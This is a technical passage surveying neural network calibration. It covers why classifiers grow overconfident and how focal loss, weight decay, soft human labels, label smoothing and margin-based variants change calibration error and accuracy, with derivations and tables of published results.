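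People have reason to keep training past the lowest held-out NLL because accuracy can still improve. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, stopping at that point would have given up most of the drop in error from 29% to 27%. When Mukhoti and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the lowest validation ECE, the cross-entropy network was better calibrated but made significantly more mistakes.

*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a ViT on CIFAR-100 and the language model Llama3-8B fine-tuned on science questions. In all three, validation ECE was lowest early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only a little. The ResNet-50 was best calibrated at epoch 60 of 200.

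### Slowing the growth with focal loss

Focal loss offers a way to test this explanation, because it weakens the pressure to become more confident without stopping training early. It multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes surer of the correct class:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ ln p

Here p is the probability of the labelled class, and γ sets the strength. Mukhoti and colleagues show that the gradient on the last layer's weights equals the cross-entropy gradient times

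g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) ln p

With γ = 3, this factor is about 1.13 at p = 0.2, 0.38 at p = 0.5 and 0.004 at p = 0.9. Training therefore moves slightly faster than under cross-entropy on examples the network gets badly wrong, and almost stops on those it already gets right with high confidence. Consistent with this, the last-layer weights were larger under focal loss at first, but the cross-entropy network's weights overtook them between epochs 150 and 250, when that network was becoming miscalibrated.

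| Dataset and network | ECE, cross-entropy | ECE, focal loss (γ = 3) | Test error, cross-entropy | Test error, focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.0435 | 0.0148 | 4.95% | 5.25% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.1752 | 0.0513 | 23.30% | 22.75% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.1532 | 0.0187 | 49.81% | 49.69% |
| News in 20 categories, convolutional network | 0.1792 | 0.0867 | 26.68% | 29.26% |
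| Sentiment of sentences, Tree-LSTM | 0.0737 | 0.1605 | 12.85% | 12.19% |

On the three image datasets, ECE fell by about two-thirds or more with little change in error. This supports the idea that growing logits cause much of the overconfidence, but focal loss also changes which examples the network learns most from, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of logit growth.

On the sentiment task, focal loss more than doubled the ECE. The best temperature after training was 0.5, so the network had become underconfident. Focal loss can cause underconfidence because it is not a proper scoring rule. With two classes and γ = 3, the expected loss for an event of probability 0.9 is lowest at a forecast of only about 0.65. If the network can memorize one-hot labels, the loss is still lowest at p = 1, as with cross-entropy, but training approaches that minimum much more slowly. The network's final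 confidence therefore depends on γ, the length of training and how fully it fits the labels.

### Depth, width, batch normalization and weight decay

Why did this problem appear in the networks of 2017 and not in those of 2005? Guo and colleagues varied four features of network design and training, mostly one at a time, and measured ECE on CIFAR-100:

| What they varied | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
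| Depth | ResNets with 64 filters per layer | ECE rose substantially with more layers |
| Width | 14-layer ResNets | ECE rose substantially with more filters per layer |
| Batch normalization | 6-layer convolutional network | ECE was higher with it, and accuracy slightly better |
| Weight decay | 110-layer ResNet | ECE fell as weight decay increased |

Deeper and wider networks can more easily fit every training label. Once they do, only higher confidence can lower the loss further. The smallest networks in the comparison were already somewhat miscalibrated, and increasing their size made this worse.

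Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network during training, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Guo and colleagues found that networks trained with it had higher expected calibration error (ECE), whether the learning rate was low or high, but they could not say why. Perhaps a network that trains more easily fits its labels sooner and spends more of its training time raising confidence, but their experiment did not test this.

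The effect of weight decay is the easiest to explain. It penalizes the squared size of the weights, so the training loss has a minimum at finite weights. In the two-class example, we can imitate it by adding λm²/2 to the training loss. A penalty of λ = 0.046 puts the minimum at m = ln 9, where confidence equals test accuracy. With λ = 0.0004, the minimum is at m = 6 and confidence is 0.998. Guo and colleagues report that by 2015 the best ImageNet networks used at most a tenth as much weight decay as their predecessors.

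Developers had little reason to use more weight decay, because they tuned it for accuracy. In the experiment with the 110-layer ResNet, calibration kept improving as weight decay increased well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy. The training loss also doesn't show how much weight decay is enough. In the two-class example, the ideal λ depends on the 90% test accuracy, which can only be measured on held-out data.

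Guo and colleagues write that they "cannot claim causality" for any of these factors. Their comparisons show that each factor was associated with ECE in the networks they tested, but all the results come from convolutional networks on one dataset of small images. Larger and more accurate networks were well calibrated by 2021, so size alone can't be enough to cause miscalibration.

### Overconfidence with fewer parameters than data

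Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that ordinary logistic regression is overconfident even when it has far fewer weights than training examples and is exactly the right model for the data. So the common explanation that deep networks are overconfident because they have more weights than training examples is at most part of the answer.

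Bai and colleagues study inputs that are each a list of d random numbers from a normal distribution. A true weight vector w* gives each input a score, and the logistic function turns the score into the probability of the label. They fit the weights to n examples by minimizing cross-entropy without regularization, and let n and d grow together with the ratio d/n fixed at a small value. For every predicted probability p between 0.5 and 1, the true probability is lower than p by an amount roughly proportional to d/n.

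The data in this case are not separable, so the weights stay finite, and the overconfidence comes from estimation error. The fitted weight vector points in a slightly different direction from w*, partly because it has fitted chance patterns in the training labels. As a result, its scores are on average more extreme than the true scores of the same inputs. If the true score were on average 0.9 times the fitted one, for example, a prediction of 0.90 would correspond to a true probability of about 0.88. The true scores also vary around that average. Because the logistic curve flattens at high scores, a true score above the average raises the probability less than one equally far below lowers it, so the average true probability is slightly lower still.

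Simulations with d = 100 closely matched the theory. Logistic regression was overconfident at every sample size from 400 to 10,000, and most overconfident at 400. Bai and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images from five classes, with 3,072 input values per image. The classifier was also overconfident, even though real photographs satisfy none of the theorem's assumptions about the data.

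Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident depends on the shape of the curve that turns its scores into probabilities. Bai and colleagues constructed a curve that bends upwards for small positive scores, and it produced slight underconfidence, but only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51. They also note that regularization generally reduces the calibration error of logistic regression.

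In logistic regression, the number of weights equals the number of input values, so the theorem can't separate the effect of a larger model from that of more complex data. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) separates them by using a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so that trainable weights can be added without changing the data. Without regularization, the network was overconfident at every size, and most overconfident when it had just enough weights to fit all the training labels. At that size, its confidence carried no information about the true probabilities, so predictions made with 0.75 confidence were right only half the time. Adding more weights beyond that point improved calibration.

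Clarté and colleagues also found the conflict between accuracy and calibration that Guo and colleagues had seen with weight decay. The regularization strength that gave the fewest test errors left the network overconfident, while the strength that gave the lowest test loss improved calibration but made some of the larger networks underconfident. Their model uses normally distributed inputs and doesn't learn its own features, so its exact thresholds may not apply to a ResNet. But it does show that parameter count is a poor predictor of overconfidence. How closely a network fits its training labels and how many examples it trains on matter more.

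### Labels that hide disagreement

One-hot labels can also hide uncertainty about the right answer. Suppose 70% of people who look at a certain kind of blurry photo see a cat and 30% see a dog. If each label comes from one randomly chosen person, about 70% of these photos will be labeled cat. A network that learns this general pattern will give cat a probability of 0.7, and it will become certain only if it memorizes individual labels.

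If each label comes from a majority vote, all of these photographs are labeled cat, so the correct predicted probability for that label is 1, even with unlimited data and no memorization. A network that outputs 1 is overconfident about what any one person would say. Standard ECE won't show this, because the test labels usually come from a vote as well and the network is calibrated to the vote.

In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on CIFAR-10H, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with about 51 human labels per image. They drew test labels at random from the human answers and computed ECE against them. A ResNet-50 with 97.3% accuracy had an ECE of 0.050. Temperature scaling fitted to majority votes reduced it only to 0.043, but fitting the temperature to the full set of human answers reduced it to 0.015. Fitting to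 one randomly chosen human answer per image worked equally well, which shows that the problem came from using majority votes and not from having only one label per image.

The effect is much larger where people disagree more. ChaosNLI has 100 human answers for each pair of sentences on whether one follows from the other. On this dataset, the language model RoBERTa-Large had an ECE of 0.278 against the human answers. Fitting the temperature to votes reduced it to 0.106, and fitting it to the human answers reduced it to 0.032. Within each dataset, the calibration error after fitting to votes was larger on examples with more disagreement.

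Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, found the same ordering with other models. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, a temperature fitted to one-hot labels gave a worse Brier score against human answers than one fitted to those answers. The average difference was 0.003 on CIFAR-10H and 0.079 on ChaosNLI. The small difference for images is consistent with the result for Tao, Luo and colleagues' ResNet-50, whose Brier score improved by only 0.002 even as its ECE fell by almost two-thirds. Some of the difference Dogah found may come from the fitting method, since he chose one temperature to minimize NLL and the other to minimize the Brier score.

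Some of the gap between a network's answers and its annotators' comes from ordinary overconfidence rather than hidden disagreement among the annotators. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) examined models that rate the severity of cyberbullying, using five human labels per comment. Temperature scaling, which adjusts confidence with a single temperature, closed about half the gap without using any information about how annotators disagreed. Training on the full label distributions improved only a little on calibration.

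All of these comparisons adjust confidence after training, so they do not measure how much of a network's overconfidence its labels caused. Xie and colleagues addressed that question more directly by dividing CIFAR-10 images into two groups according to how confident the ResNet-50 was at epoch 60, when its ECE was lowest. As training continued, the network remained confident about the images it had been sure of, while its confidence on the uncertain images rose to nearly the same level. Whether the uncertain images were ambiguous or merely difficult, training on one-hot targets erased most of the difference in confidence between the two groups.

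Xie and colleagues then added a penalty for moving away from the epoch-60 predictions, which in effect gives each image its own soft target. This kept confidence lower on the uncertain images. Thulasidasan and colleagues' mixup experiments also suggest that one-hot targets contribute to overconfidence, since mixing images without mixing their labels did not improve calibration as much as mixing both.

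## How does label smoothing change the confidence a network is trained to give?

Label smoothing trains a network towards a confidence slightly below 1. With one-hot targets, a network that has fitted all its training labels can always lower its loss by widening the gap between the correct class's logit and the others. Under label smoothing, the loss is lowest at a particular gap, and widening the gap further increases the loss.

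Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, introduced the method to make ImageNet classifiers more accurate, and reported its effect on error rates but not on calibration. They had two objections to one-hot targets. A network that learns to give every training label full probability may not generalize, and very large logit gaps make it slow to adapt, because the gradient on each logit never exceeds 1 in size. Their remedy takes a share ε of the probability away from the one-hot target y and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

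t_k = (1 − ε) y_k + ε/K

### A finite best logit gap

With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the labelled class and 0.01 for each of the others. The gradient on the logits is still the output minus the target, so training settles when the output equals the target. Softmax can produce 0.91 and 0.01 with finite logits. The labelled class has to be 91 times as probable as each other class, which takes a logit gap of ln 91, or 4.5. In general, the best gap is

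g = ln(K/ε + 1 − K)

With 1,000 classes and the same ε, the targets are 0.9001 and 0.0001, and the best gap is ln 9,001, or 9.1. The gap is twice as large for about the same confidence because the labelled class has to outweigh 999 others.

The table shows both losses for one training example with ten classes, where the labelled class leads every other class by the same gap.

| Logit gap | Confidence | Loss, one-hot target | Loss, ε = 0.1 |
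|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.451 | 0.797 | 0.977 |
| 4 | 0.858 | 0.153 | 0.513 |
| 4.5 (ln 91) | 0.910 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 0.978 | 0.022 | 0.562 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 0.900 |

With three classes and ε = 0.1, the smoothed target for the cat photograph is 0.933 for cat and 0.033 each for dog and fox. If the cat logit is 10 above both others, training on the one-hot target still raises it slightly, but with the smoothed target the loss gradient with respect to the cat logit is +0.067, so training lowers that logit.

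### Splitting the loss in two

Cross-entropy is a weighted sum over the target's probabilities, so the smoothed loss splits into two parts:

L = −Σ_k [(1 − ε) y_k + ε/K] ln p_k

= (1 − ε) × (−Σ_k y_k ln p_k) + ε × (−(1/K) Σ_k ln p_k)

With label smoothing, the loss is (1 − ε) times the ordinary cross-entropy plus ε times the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, which gives every class a probability of 1/K. The second term grows without limit as the network's predicted probability for any class approaches zero.

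Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MaxSup*, rewrite the same loss in terms of logits:

L = ordinary cross-entropy + ε (z_y − z̄)

Here z_y is the logit of the labelled class and z̄ is the mean of all the logits. The added term pushes z_y down with a constant gradient of ε(1 − 1/K), which is 0.09 with ten classes and ε = 0.1. Ordinary cross-entropy pushes z_y up with a gradient of size 1 − p, which shrinks as the probability p of the labelled class rises. The two gradients cancel at p = 0.91.

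The downward pull also acts on training examples that the network gets wrong, where the labelled class's logit is already too low. Zhou and colleagues call this error amplification and argue that it makes networks too sure of their mistakes. To test this, they trained DeiT-Small, a small vision transformer, on ImageNet with different parts of the penalty. Accuracy was 74.21% with no penalty and 75.91% with ordinary label smoothing. Penalizing only the labelled class's gaps to lower-scoring classes gave 75.98%, and penalizing only its gaps to higher-scoring classes gave 73.63%.

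"Amplification" is a strong word for this, because the net force still pushes towards the label. If the cat photograph were labelled fox, the combined force closing the gap between the cat and fox logits would be 1.80 with a one-hot target and 1.70 with ε = 0.1. Smoothing slows the correction of errors but doesn't reverse it, though the slower correction can still hurt a model that has to rank its answers by confidence.

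### The entropy penalty

A more direct way to discourage certainty is to reward entropy, H(p) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k, which is zero for a certain prediction and ln K for a uniform one. Szegedy and colleagues mentioned this option but did not try it. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, did, using the loss

L = −ln p_y − β H(p)

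where β sets the strength of the penalty. They point out that the two methods are mirror images. Both penalize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prediction p and the uniform distribution u, a measure of how far apart two distributions are that depends on which comes first. Label smoothing uses KL(u‖p), which counts all classes equally, so a single class with a probability near zero is expensive. The entropy penalty uses KL(p‖u), which weights each class by its predicted probability. Near-zero classes then hardly matter, and the divergence can't exceed ln K.

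Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, place label smoothing and the confidence penalty at opposite ends of one family of penalties. They show that only label smoothing's penalty becomes infinite when a probability is exactly zero, and consider this a drawback for generating text, where some words should be impossible. A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so for ordinary classifiers the two methods differ in how strongly they push confidence down when it is high.

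The entropy penalty also has a finite best gap. For a memorized label with equal gaps g to all other classes, setting the gradient to zero gives p × g = 1/β, where p is the confidence. With ten classes, a β of about 0.24 gives the same confidence as ε = 0.1, which is 0.91. With 1,000 classes, the same β gives a confidence of only 0.57, while ε = 0.1 still gives 0.90. A good value of ε therefore seems easier to carry over to a new task than a good value of β. When Pereyra and colleagues tuned both methods on digits, CIFAR-10, language modelling and translation, the best ε was 0.1 every time, but the best β was 1.0, 0.1, 2.0 and 2.5 respectively.

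With enough tuning, the choice between label smoothing and an entropy penalty may not matter much. When Meister and colleagues tuned more finely on three translation datasets, label smoothing raised BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, by 0.6, 1.5 and 2.3 points, and the entropy penalty raised it by 0.5, 1.8 and 2.2.

Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues show in *The Devil is in the Margin* that both methods approximate a penalty proportional to the distances between the highest logit and the others, which pulls the logits towards equality however small those distances already are. They propose penalizing only distances above a chosen margin. This matters for ambiguous images. If the true probability of the top class is 0.80 and nine other classes share the rest equally, the correct distance between the highest logit and each of the others is 3.6. A margin of 6 would not penalize that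 prediction, but label smoothing would still reduce the distance.

### Underconfident with unlimited data

How far label smoothing lowers such a prediction follows from the average target, which the output matches when data are unlimited. If class k is the correct label for a share π_k of images of one kind, the population optimum, meaning the best output with unlimited data, is

p_k = (1 − ε) π_k + ε/K

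With ten classes and ε = 0.1, label smoothing turns a true probability of 0.80 into 0.73 and a true probability of 1 into 0.91. Smoothing lowers the top class's probability π by ε(π − 1/K), where K is the number of classes, so confidence is too low on every image except those where all classes are equally likely. Averaged over all images, this gives an ECE of ε × (accuracy − 1/K). A ten-class network with 90% accuracy would have an ECE of 0.08, and more data would not reduce it.

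Treating smoothing as label noise also explains the bias. *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (2020) notes that the smoothed target is the average result of replacing each label, with probability ε, with a class drawn at random. A network that fits the smoothed targets perfectly would be calibrated on test labels randomized in the same way. Real test labels lack this added noise, so the network is underconfident on them.

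*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) proves that label smoothing is equivalent to combining the labels with a Bayesian prior that treats all classes as equally likely. The proof assumes the same prior for every input, so a clear image of a cat gets as much smoothing as a blurry one.

In principle, we can undo the bias by computing (p − ε/K)/(1 − ε), which turns 0.73 back into 0.80. Yamasaki and Tanaka (2023), in *Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification*, show that this can give invalid probabilities, because a real network's outputs can fall outside the range of its targets. When K = 10 and ε = 0.1, the corrected values can be anything from −0.011 to 1.1. They suggest smoothing both the target and the network's output inside the loss. The population optimum is then the true probability, but the best logit gap for a one-hot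 label is infinite again. In their experiment with a neural network, this version did better than ordinary label smoothing, which led them to doubt that limiting the logits is what makes label smoothing useful.

### How the bias can offset overfitting

A method that is underconfident with unlimited data can still lower ECE on a real dataset, because real training errs in the other direction. The earlier two-class example, with a network that gets every training example right but only 90% of test examples, shows how this works. If the two logits differ by m, the smoothed training loss is

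ln(1 + e^−m) + (ε/2) m

With ε = 0.2, the training loss is ln(1 + e^−m) + 0.1m, the same as the test loss of that network. Minimizing the training loss therefore minimizes the test loss, and confidence settles at 0.90 with an ECE of zero. With ε = 0.1, confidence settles at 0.95 and the ECE is 0.05. With ε = 0.4, confidence settles at 0.80 and the network is underconfident, with an ECE of 0.10, as large as the ECE from overconfidence after endless training on one-hot targets.

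The right ε therefore depends on how much the network overfits, which we can't determine from the training labels. In this example, half of ε has to equal the test error rate. For K classes, the same reasoning requires ε(K − 1)/K to equal the test error rate, but the resulting ε is usually too large for real networks. In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) trained a ResNet-56 to about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The rule gives an ε of about 0.28, but 0.05 was enough to make the network well calibrated.

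The rule overshoots because it assumes that a network is as confident on new images as on the ones it has memorized. With one-hot targets, Müller and colleagues' network had an ECE of 0.150 and was overconfident throughout, so its average test confidence was about 0.87 rather than 1. Label smoothing therefore had to lower that average by only about 0.15 to match the network's accuracy. Limiting the logits on training images probably also lowers confidence more on uncertain test images than on easy ones.

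Other regularization uses up part of the required smoothing. Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, solved a simplified model in which training can choose the last hidden layer's output for each image freely, subject to weight decay. Their solution implies a best gap of

g = ln(K/(ε + w) + 1 − K)

where w is proportional to the strength of weight decay. Weight decay simply adds to ε in this model, so ε = 0.05 with w = 0.05 gives the same confidence on training images as ε = 0.1 alone. If the two add up to 1 or more, all logits are equal and the network learns nothing. The same amount of smoothing can thus suit one dataset and overshoot on another, as happened in their own experiments with ε = 0.05, which lowered ECE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but raised it on STL-10, another ten-class image dataset.

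Newer methods try to set the smoothing strength separately for each example. *FedLAS* (Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge, 2026) criticizes ordinary label smoothing for using one fixed rule that can only correct overconfidence. Its method estimates the network's confidence about each example from the size of the last hidden layer's output, then raises or lowers the smoothing as needed at each training step.

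### Tight, evenly spaced clusters

Label smoothing also changes how a network represents images. The last hidden layer turns each image into a list of numbers x, and the output layer compares x with a list of weights w_k for each class, which Müller and colleagues call the class's template. They explain the link between logits and distance with the identity

‖x − w_k‖² = x·x − 2 x·w_k + w_k·w_k

The first term is the same for every class, and the last usually varies little between classes, so a larger logit x·w_k means the image is closer to class k's template. Smoothed targets require one high logit and equal logits for all other classes. Each training image should therefore lie close to its own class's template and equally far from the others.

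One-hot targets have no such requirement, because their loss depends only on the probability of the labelled class. In the cat example, dog has a probability of 0.114 and fox 0.042. Giving each 0.078 instead would leave the one-hot loss at 0.17 but lower the smoothed loss from 0.337 to 0.329. Label smoothing therefore pushes the network slightly towards ignoring that the cat looks more like a dog than a fox.

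To show the effect, Müller and colleagues chose three classes and projected the last hidden layer's outputs onto the plane through those classes' templates. With one-hot targets, the training images formed broad clusters. With ε = 0.1, the clusters were much tighter and sat at the corners of a regular triangle. On ImageNet, they chose toy poodles, miniature poodles and tench, a kind of fish. With one-hot targets, the two poodle classes lay close together, and their images lay at varying distances from the tench. With label smoothing, the poodles formed an arc at a constant distance from the tench, so most of the information about how much each poodle resembled the fish was lost. Without this information, such a network is a poor teacher for smaller networks.

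The network can still be uncertain about new images when its training images form tight clusters. On CIFAR-100, the validation images spread out from the clusters towards the centre of the triangle, so the network's confidence in them still varied.

Zhou and colleagues found that, in a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, label smoothing reduced their measure of variation within classes from 0.331 to 0.254 on validation images.

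Later work describes these clusters as a stronger form of neural collapse, a pattern that appears when training continues long after a network has fitted its labels. The images of each class converge on a single point in the last hidden layer, and the points for different classes move as far apart as possible, at equal distances. Guo, Ross and colleagues trained ResNets for 800 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. Collapse occurred with and without label smoothing, but it was faster and more complete with it. When classes were equally tight, those trained with label smoothing were also more evenly spaced.

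They argue that label smoothing affects confidence in two opposing ways. It makes the weights and the last hidden layer's outputs smaller, which lowers confidence on all images. But the tighter clusters can also draw a misclassified test image closer to the centre of the wrong class, which raises confidence in the mistake. Their evidence for the second effect is that one CIFAR-10 network's loss on misclassified test images rose as its clusters tightened during training. Other things also change late in training, so this doesn't prove that the tightening caused the rise.

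Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, explain why ε can change confidence a great deal while barely affecting accuracy. They study two-class linear classifiers trained with a penalty on the logits, of which label smoothing is one example. Soudry and colleagues had shown that training without a penalty keeps widening the margin. Adding a penalty makes training cluster the logits as tightly as possible around a finite value. The direction of the weights determines how tight the cluster is, and their length then puts it in the right place. Only the direction affects which class the classifier predicts. In Beck and colleagues' simulations, the direction changed abruptly when they introduced the penalty and then stayed almost constant as they strengthened it, while the length kept changing. The result is exact only for idealized data, but it fits Guo,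 Ross and colleagues' finding that the test error of deep networks hardly changed for values of ε from 0.02 to 0.8.

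## What does label smoothing do to accuracy and calibration error?

Label smoothing usually makes image classifiers slightly more accurate. It changes ECE much more, but can raise or lower it, depending on how overconfident the network would have been without smoothing.

### Small gains in accuracy

Label smoothing lowered the ImageNet error rate of Szegedy and colleagues' Inception-v2 network from 23.1% to 22.8%. Müller and colleagues also saw small effects at ε = 0.1. Accuracy rose from 72.1% to 72.7% for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, stayed at 80.9% for Inception-v4 on ImageNet, and fell from 86.8% to 86.7% for the older AlexNet on CIFAR-10.

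More recent results are similar. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, 2026) compared smoothed and one-hot targets in five combinations of network and image dataset. Label smoothing raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points in four of them and lowered it by 0.1 in the fifth. In two of the four, the gain was smaller than the typical variation between training runs.

Larger gains tend to come from weak baselines. In *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration*, Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer ResNet with ten times the usual number of filters, on CIFAR-100. Smoothing raised its accuracy from 70.8% to 73.6%, but Horowitz and Gal reached 76.8% with the same architecture and one-hot targets. Bahavan and colleagues report that smoothing raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 65.6% to 82.7% on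 photographs of 200 bird species. The one-hot run probably went badly, since they trained each method only once and every other loss they tried also beat one-hot cross-entropy by at least nine points.

### Results that point both ways

In the best-known results, label smoothing reduces calibration error. Müller and colleagues used it with ε = 0.05 to cut the ECE of their ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 from 0.150 to 0.024. On ImageNet, they cut Inception-v4's ECE from 0.071 to 0.035 with ε = 0.1, without much tuning.

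Thulasidasan and colleagues found that label smoothing with ε = 0.1 raised both the accuracy and the ECE of a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 95.1% to 95.5% and ECE from 0.023 to 0.089. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 78.3% to 79.1% and ECE from 0.049 to 0.066. In their experiments with other networks, label smoothing generally lowered ECE.

The table orders these and some other results by the ECE of the one-hot network.

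| Dataset | Network | Source | ECE, one-hot | ECE, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | Ni and colleagues | 0.216 | 0.060 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | Müller and colleagues | 0.150 | 0.024 |
| ImageNet | Inception-v4 | Müller and colleagues | 0.071 | 0.035 |
| Bird species | ResNet-101 | Liu and colleagues | 0.068 | 0.052 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | Ni and colleagues | 0.064 | 0.028 |
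| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Liu and colleagues | 0.059 | 0.028 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | Thulasidasan and colleagues | 0.049 | 0.066 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50 | Ni and colleagues | 0.044 | 0.016 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | WideResNet-28-10 | Ni and colleagues | 0.033 | 0.038 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Thulasidasan and colleagues | 0.023 | 0.089 |

These papers and the experiments of Horowitz and Gal give figures for 19 such comparisons. Smoothing lowered ECE in all ten where the one-hot network's ECE was above 0.05, and raised it in four of the nine where it was below 0.05. But smoothing can also raise an ECE that is already high. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50-based network to classify every pixel of an image, and smoothing with ε = 0.05 raised its ECE from 0.083 to 0.094.

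### Why the same ε can help or hurt

Label smoothing overcorrected the ResNet-18's overconfidence. A network with 95.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 can be overconfident by at most 0.045 on average, so an ECE of 0.089 must include substantial underconfidence. If the one-hot network was overconfident at every confidence level and the smoothed one was underconfident at every level, average confidence fell from about 0.97 to 0.87 on CIFAR-10 and from about 0.83 to 0.72 on CIFAR-100.

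In both cases, smoothing lowered confidence by about 0.11. A drop of that size would have removed most of the overconfidence in Müller and colleagues' ResNet-56, which was 0.150. But it was larger than the ResNet-18's overconfidence, which was only 0.023 or 0.049.

The final ECEs are also close to the value that label smoothing produces at the population optimum, ε × (accuracy − 1/K). For the ResNet-18, this formula gives 0.086 on CIFAR-10 and 0.078 on CIFAR-100, compared with measured values of 0.089 and 0.066. Overfitting apparently did not make the network overconfident enough to offset the bias of the smoothed targets.

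Liu and colleagues varied ε for a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, and their results follow the formula closely from ε = 0.1 upwards:

| ε | Accuracy | Measured ECE | ECE at the population optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.02% | 0.037 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 65.78% | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| 0.1 | 65.02% | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| 0.2 | 65.39% | 0.121 | 0.130 |
| 0.3 | 65.60% | 0.180 | 0.195 |

Between ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.3, ECE grew almost sixfold while accuracy barely changed. Someone who tunes ε for accuracy alone would therefore not notice the underconfidence. In one of Müller and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 kept rising up to ε = 0.6, where the target gives the labelled class a probability of only 0.46.

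### What sets the baseline

On CIFAR-100, Müller and colleagues' one-hot network had three times the ECE of Thulasidasan and colleagues' one-hot network. Training length can't explain the difference, because the first network trained for about 205 epochs and the second for 200.

Weight decay is a more likely cause. Thulasidasan and colleagues set it to 0.0005. Müller and colleagues set it to 0.0001 and also multiplied the cross-entropy by three, so their weight decay was about 15 times weaker relative to the loss, if both groups' software defines it the same way. Weaker weight decay leaves more overconfidence for smoothing to remove. The two groups also used different ResNets, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from weight decay.

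Results also depend on the checkpoint, the saved version of the network that researchers evaluate. Thulasidasan and colleagues report the epoch with the best validation accuracy, which can come before the end of training, when overconfidence is usually greatest. But selecting for accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration. Müller and colleagues chose the Inception-v4 checkpoint that way, and its ECE was still 0.071.

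Horowitz and Gal instead evaluate the checkpoint from the epoch with the lowest validation NLL. Their ResNet-50, trained on one-hot labels for at most 200 epochs, had an ECE of 0.059 on CIFAR-100. Mukhoti and colleagues trained the same architecture for 350 epochs and reported 0.175. For the WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, Horowitz and Gal measured 0.082 and Ni and colleagues measured 0.216. These pairs differ in more than the checkpoint, but they show that baseline ECE can vary widely for the same architecture and dataset.

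Even with a well-chosen checkpoint, choosing ε remains a problem. Horowitz and Gal chose between 0.05 and 0.1 by validation NLL, but smoothing still raised the ECE of their CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 from 0.025 to 0.040. Both values were probably too large, because at this network's accuracy, the population optimum for even the smaller value has an ECE of 0.042.

### Smoothing only beyond a margin

Margin-based label smoothing, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds a penalty to ordinary cross-entropy for logit distances above a margin:

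L = cross-entropy + λ Σ_k max(0, z_max − z_k − m)

Here z_max is the highest logit and m is the margin. Liu and colleagues fixed λ at 0.1 and used validation data to choose m = 6 for CIFAR-10 and m = 10 for Tiny-ImageNet.

With a ResNet-50, the margin method had an ECE of 0.012 on CIFAR-10 and 0.016 on Tiny-ImageNet, while label smoothing had 0.028 and 0.032. Setting the margin to zero, which makes the penalty similar to label smoothing, gave 0.037 on CIFAR-10 and 0.025 on Tiny-ImageNet, so using a nonzero margin seems to reduce calibration error.

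However, they did not tune the label-smoothing baseline, but took ε = 0.05 from earlier papers. That value was the best of the four in their Tiny-ImageNet experiment, but it was also the smallest they tried.

The margin method's advantage over label smoothing on CIFAR-10 also depends on how predictions are binned. Switching from equal-width bins to bins that hold equal numbers of predictions raises the margin method's ECE from 0.012 to 0.032 and label smoothing's from 0.028 to 0.039. One likely reason is that the margin penalty gives many predictions similar confidences, so opposite errors cancel out within a single equal-width bin.

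### Setting the strength for each example

FeDLaS, the 2026 method from Bahavan and colleagues, calculates the smoothing strength of training example i as

ε_i = 2ε / (1 + exp(−β s n))

Here n measures how large the last hidden layer's output is for this example, in standard deviations above or below a running average. A small additional network sets s to +1 if it classifies the example as overconfident and to −1 if it classifies it as underconfident. β controls how strongly ε_i responds. With ε = 0.05, β = 4 and n = 0.5, the smoothing strength ε_i is 0.088 when s = +1 and 0.012 when s = −1.

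The same adjustment can control the strength of the margin penalty. The table gives the ECE of both versions beside the methods they modify.

| Dataset and network | Label smoothing | Label smoothing + FeDLaS | Margin method | Margin method + FeDLaS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.054 | 0.043 | 0.050 | 0.044 |
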